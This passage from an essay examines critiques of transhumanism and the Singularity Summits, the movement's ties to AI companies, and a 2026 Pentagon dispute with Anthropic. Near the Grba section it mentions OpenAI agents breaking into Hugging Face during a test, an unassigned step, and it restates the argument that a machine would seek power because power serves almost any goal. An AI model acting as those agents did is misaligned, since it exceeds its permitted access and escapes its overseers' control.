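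Elected governments don't fit any of the three. Taillandier calls all of these ideas liberal, but none of them involves people making history mainly by arguing, organising and voting. Hughes and Hibbard are exceptions, and their isolation may help explain why the Summit's organisers overlooked regulation.

Bell and Taillandier also find that transhumanists on both the left and the right give scientific or economic elites the task of leading everyone else. They describe Bostrom's singleton as a form of "technocratic internationalism". Goertzel, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, used the harsher phrase "AI vanguardism". This criticism is fairer to the Institute's plan than to the concept of a singleton, which includes a democratic world republic, although nothing in the concept makes that form more likely.

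### The charge of eugenics

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in April 2024, was a harsher attack. It was written by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once supported the ideas it criticises. They coined TESCREAL as a name for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper argues that these movements inherited their values from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, along with prejudices about race, class, sex and disability. It also argues that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence now harm marginalised people and concentrate power while talking of "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

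Good evidence supports the historical part of the charge. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, an early transhumanist, criticised eugenicists who used biology to justify inequality, but Bell and Taillandier quote him hoping to prevent the birth of an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later led Britain's Eugenics Society. In a 1996 message to the Extropians list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the message.

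Most participants in the Singularity debate wanted people to choose their own enhancements, whereas the worst eugenic policies sterilised people by force. Gebru and Torres answer this point by distinguishing two waves of eugenics, the second of which relies on genetic technology and emphasises intelligence, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Individual choices can still add up to a society that treats some lives as less worth having, as McKibben's argument about competing parents also suggests.

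The connection between those ideas and today's products is the weakest part of the argument. Torres writes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the ideologies are a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build general AI. The ideologies probably inspired some of the founders, but profit and military rivalry would be enough to keep the companies going. Language models also pick up prejudice from the human writing they train on, so a company whose staff had never heard of the Extropians would have the same problem.

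Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can work out how to test them. A hospital can check a program's X-ray readings against patients' later diagnoses, but no list of tests covers everything people ask of a chatbot. This is sound engineering advice whatever one thinks of the history. It is unlikely to prevail by itself, because general systems are already popular and companies earn money from them.

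### The reply in *Asterisk*, and a second critique

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan grants that the label picks out assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But Brennan accuses Torres of assigning a single ideology to people who disagree about nearly everything that matters, which is like treating Republicans and Democrats as one ideology because both believe in elections. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to halt AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

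Brennan argues that the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years needs no unusual philosophy to worry about it more than about climate change. This is largely right, and AI progress since 2024 has made advanced AI harder to dismiss as fantasy. But two people can agree about the danger and still disagree about who should decide what to do. Brennan mostly answers Torres's essays on longtermism and says little about eugenics, but concedes that the discussion needs more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

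The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) argues in a conference paper, *Insidious Imaginaries*, that talk of superintelligence rests on vague concepts and serves the AI industry by making its products seem more powerful. He sees no reason to think that software built to pursue one goal would try to dominate anyone on its own initiative.

That last point misses the argument he is attacking. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument does not require a machine to want domination for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 also took a step nobody had assigned them. Grba is more persuasive about values. He complains that engineers write about aligning AI with "human" interests as if everyone shared them, and so avoid present conflicts over wealth and power. Hibbard had made a similar point in his reply to Kurzweil.

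### Who was missing?

The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* shows who had a public voice. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute was the only woman to give a talk in both 2006 and 2007. Martine Rothblatt, who ran United Therapeutics, helped pay for the 2006 meeting but did not speak. Neither year's programme included a legislator, a trade unionist or anyone speaking for people in poor countries, though Marshall Brain discussed robots and unemployment in 2008.

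Bell and Taillandier, whose own study covers only male writers, cite a 1998 discussion of the lack of women on the Extropians list, headed "Where Are the Women?" An outsider such as a union official might have asked who would pay for retraining, and a disability campaigner might have asked who decides which traits count as improvements, though their forecasts would not necessarily have been better. Dale Carrico, a long-standing critic of transhumanism, argues that futurists substitute the fears and fantasies of a small group for open political argument among people with different stakes in technology.

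### From the Summits to the laboratories

That small group turned out to matter, because some of its members and guests went on to found or finance leading AI companies.

| Person | Part in the movement | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Advised and funded the Singularity Institute, and moderated the 2006 Summit | Early investor in DeepMind and one of OpenAI's first backers |
| Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | Spoke at the 2010 Summit | Co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 |
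| Jaan Tallinn | Spoke at the 2011 Summit | Invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, and co-founded two organisations that study existential risk |
| Nick Bostrom | Spoke at the 2006 Summit | Directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024 |

The Summits also invited sceptics, so speaking at one does not prove that someone shared the organisers' beliefs. Investment in AI safety is better evidence. Bell and Taillandier put it at more than $300 million since 2015 and trace part of the case for it to Bostrom's work. The movement also helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though Yudkowsky, its best-known member, now wants governments to stop the kind of research they do.

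Gleiberman goes further and calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In her account, transhumanists learned around 2002 that talking about safety would win more support than talking about immortality, and they kept the same goals. The continuity she describes is real, and Hughes did recommend a change of image, but calling the movement a Trojan horse implies deception. Yudkowsky's writings from 2000 to 2006 show him losing confidence in his plan for reasons unrelated to publicity.

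### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who should steer AI came before American judges. Anthropic had asked the government for assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October.

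The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

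None of the four answers from the early 2000s quite anticipated this. The Singularity Institute assumed that whoever built the machine would choose its aims, but here a government treated the builder's influence as a danger. An Extropian might say that a buyer and seller who disagree should stop doing business, but the government could do more than that. Supporters of democratic regulation can point out that the Pentagon answers to an elected president, and argue that a company's managers should not decide how a country defends itself. They can also point out that no legislature had voted on either of the uses Anthropic objected to. Citizens who wanted a say had to rely on a company's contract terms and on judges who disagreed with one another.

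American courts also cannot bind other countries. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) suggests a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China, which would be a small step toward the coordination Bostrom wanted. The columnist thinks governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail. Even a successful pact would settle only what neither country may build. Each government would still have to decide, with or without its citizens, how to use the technology the pact allowed.
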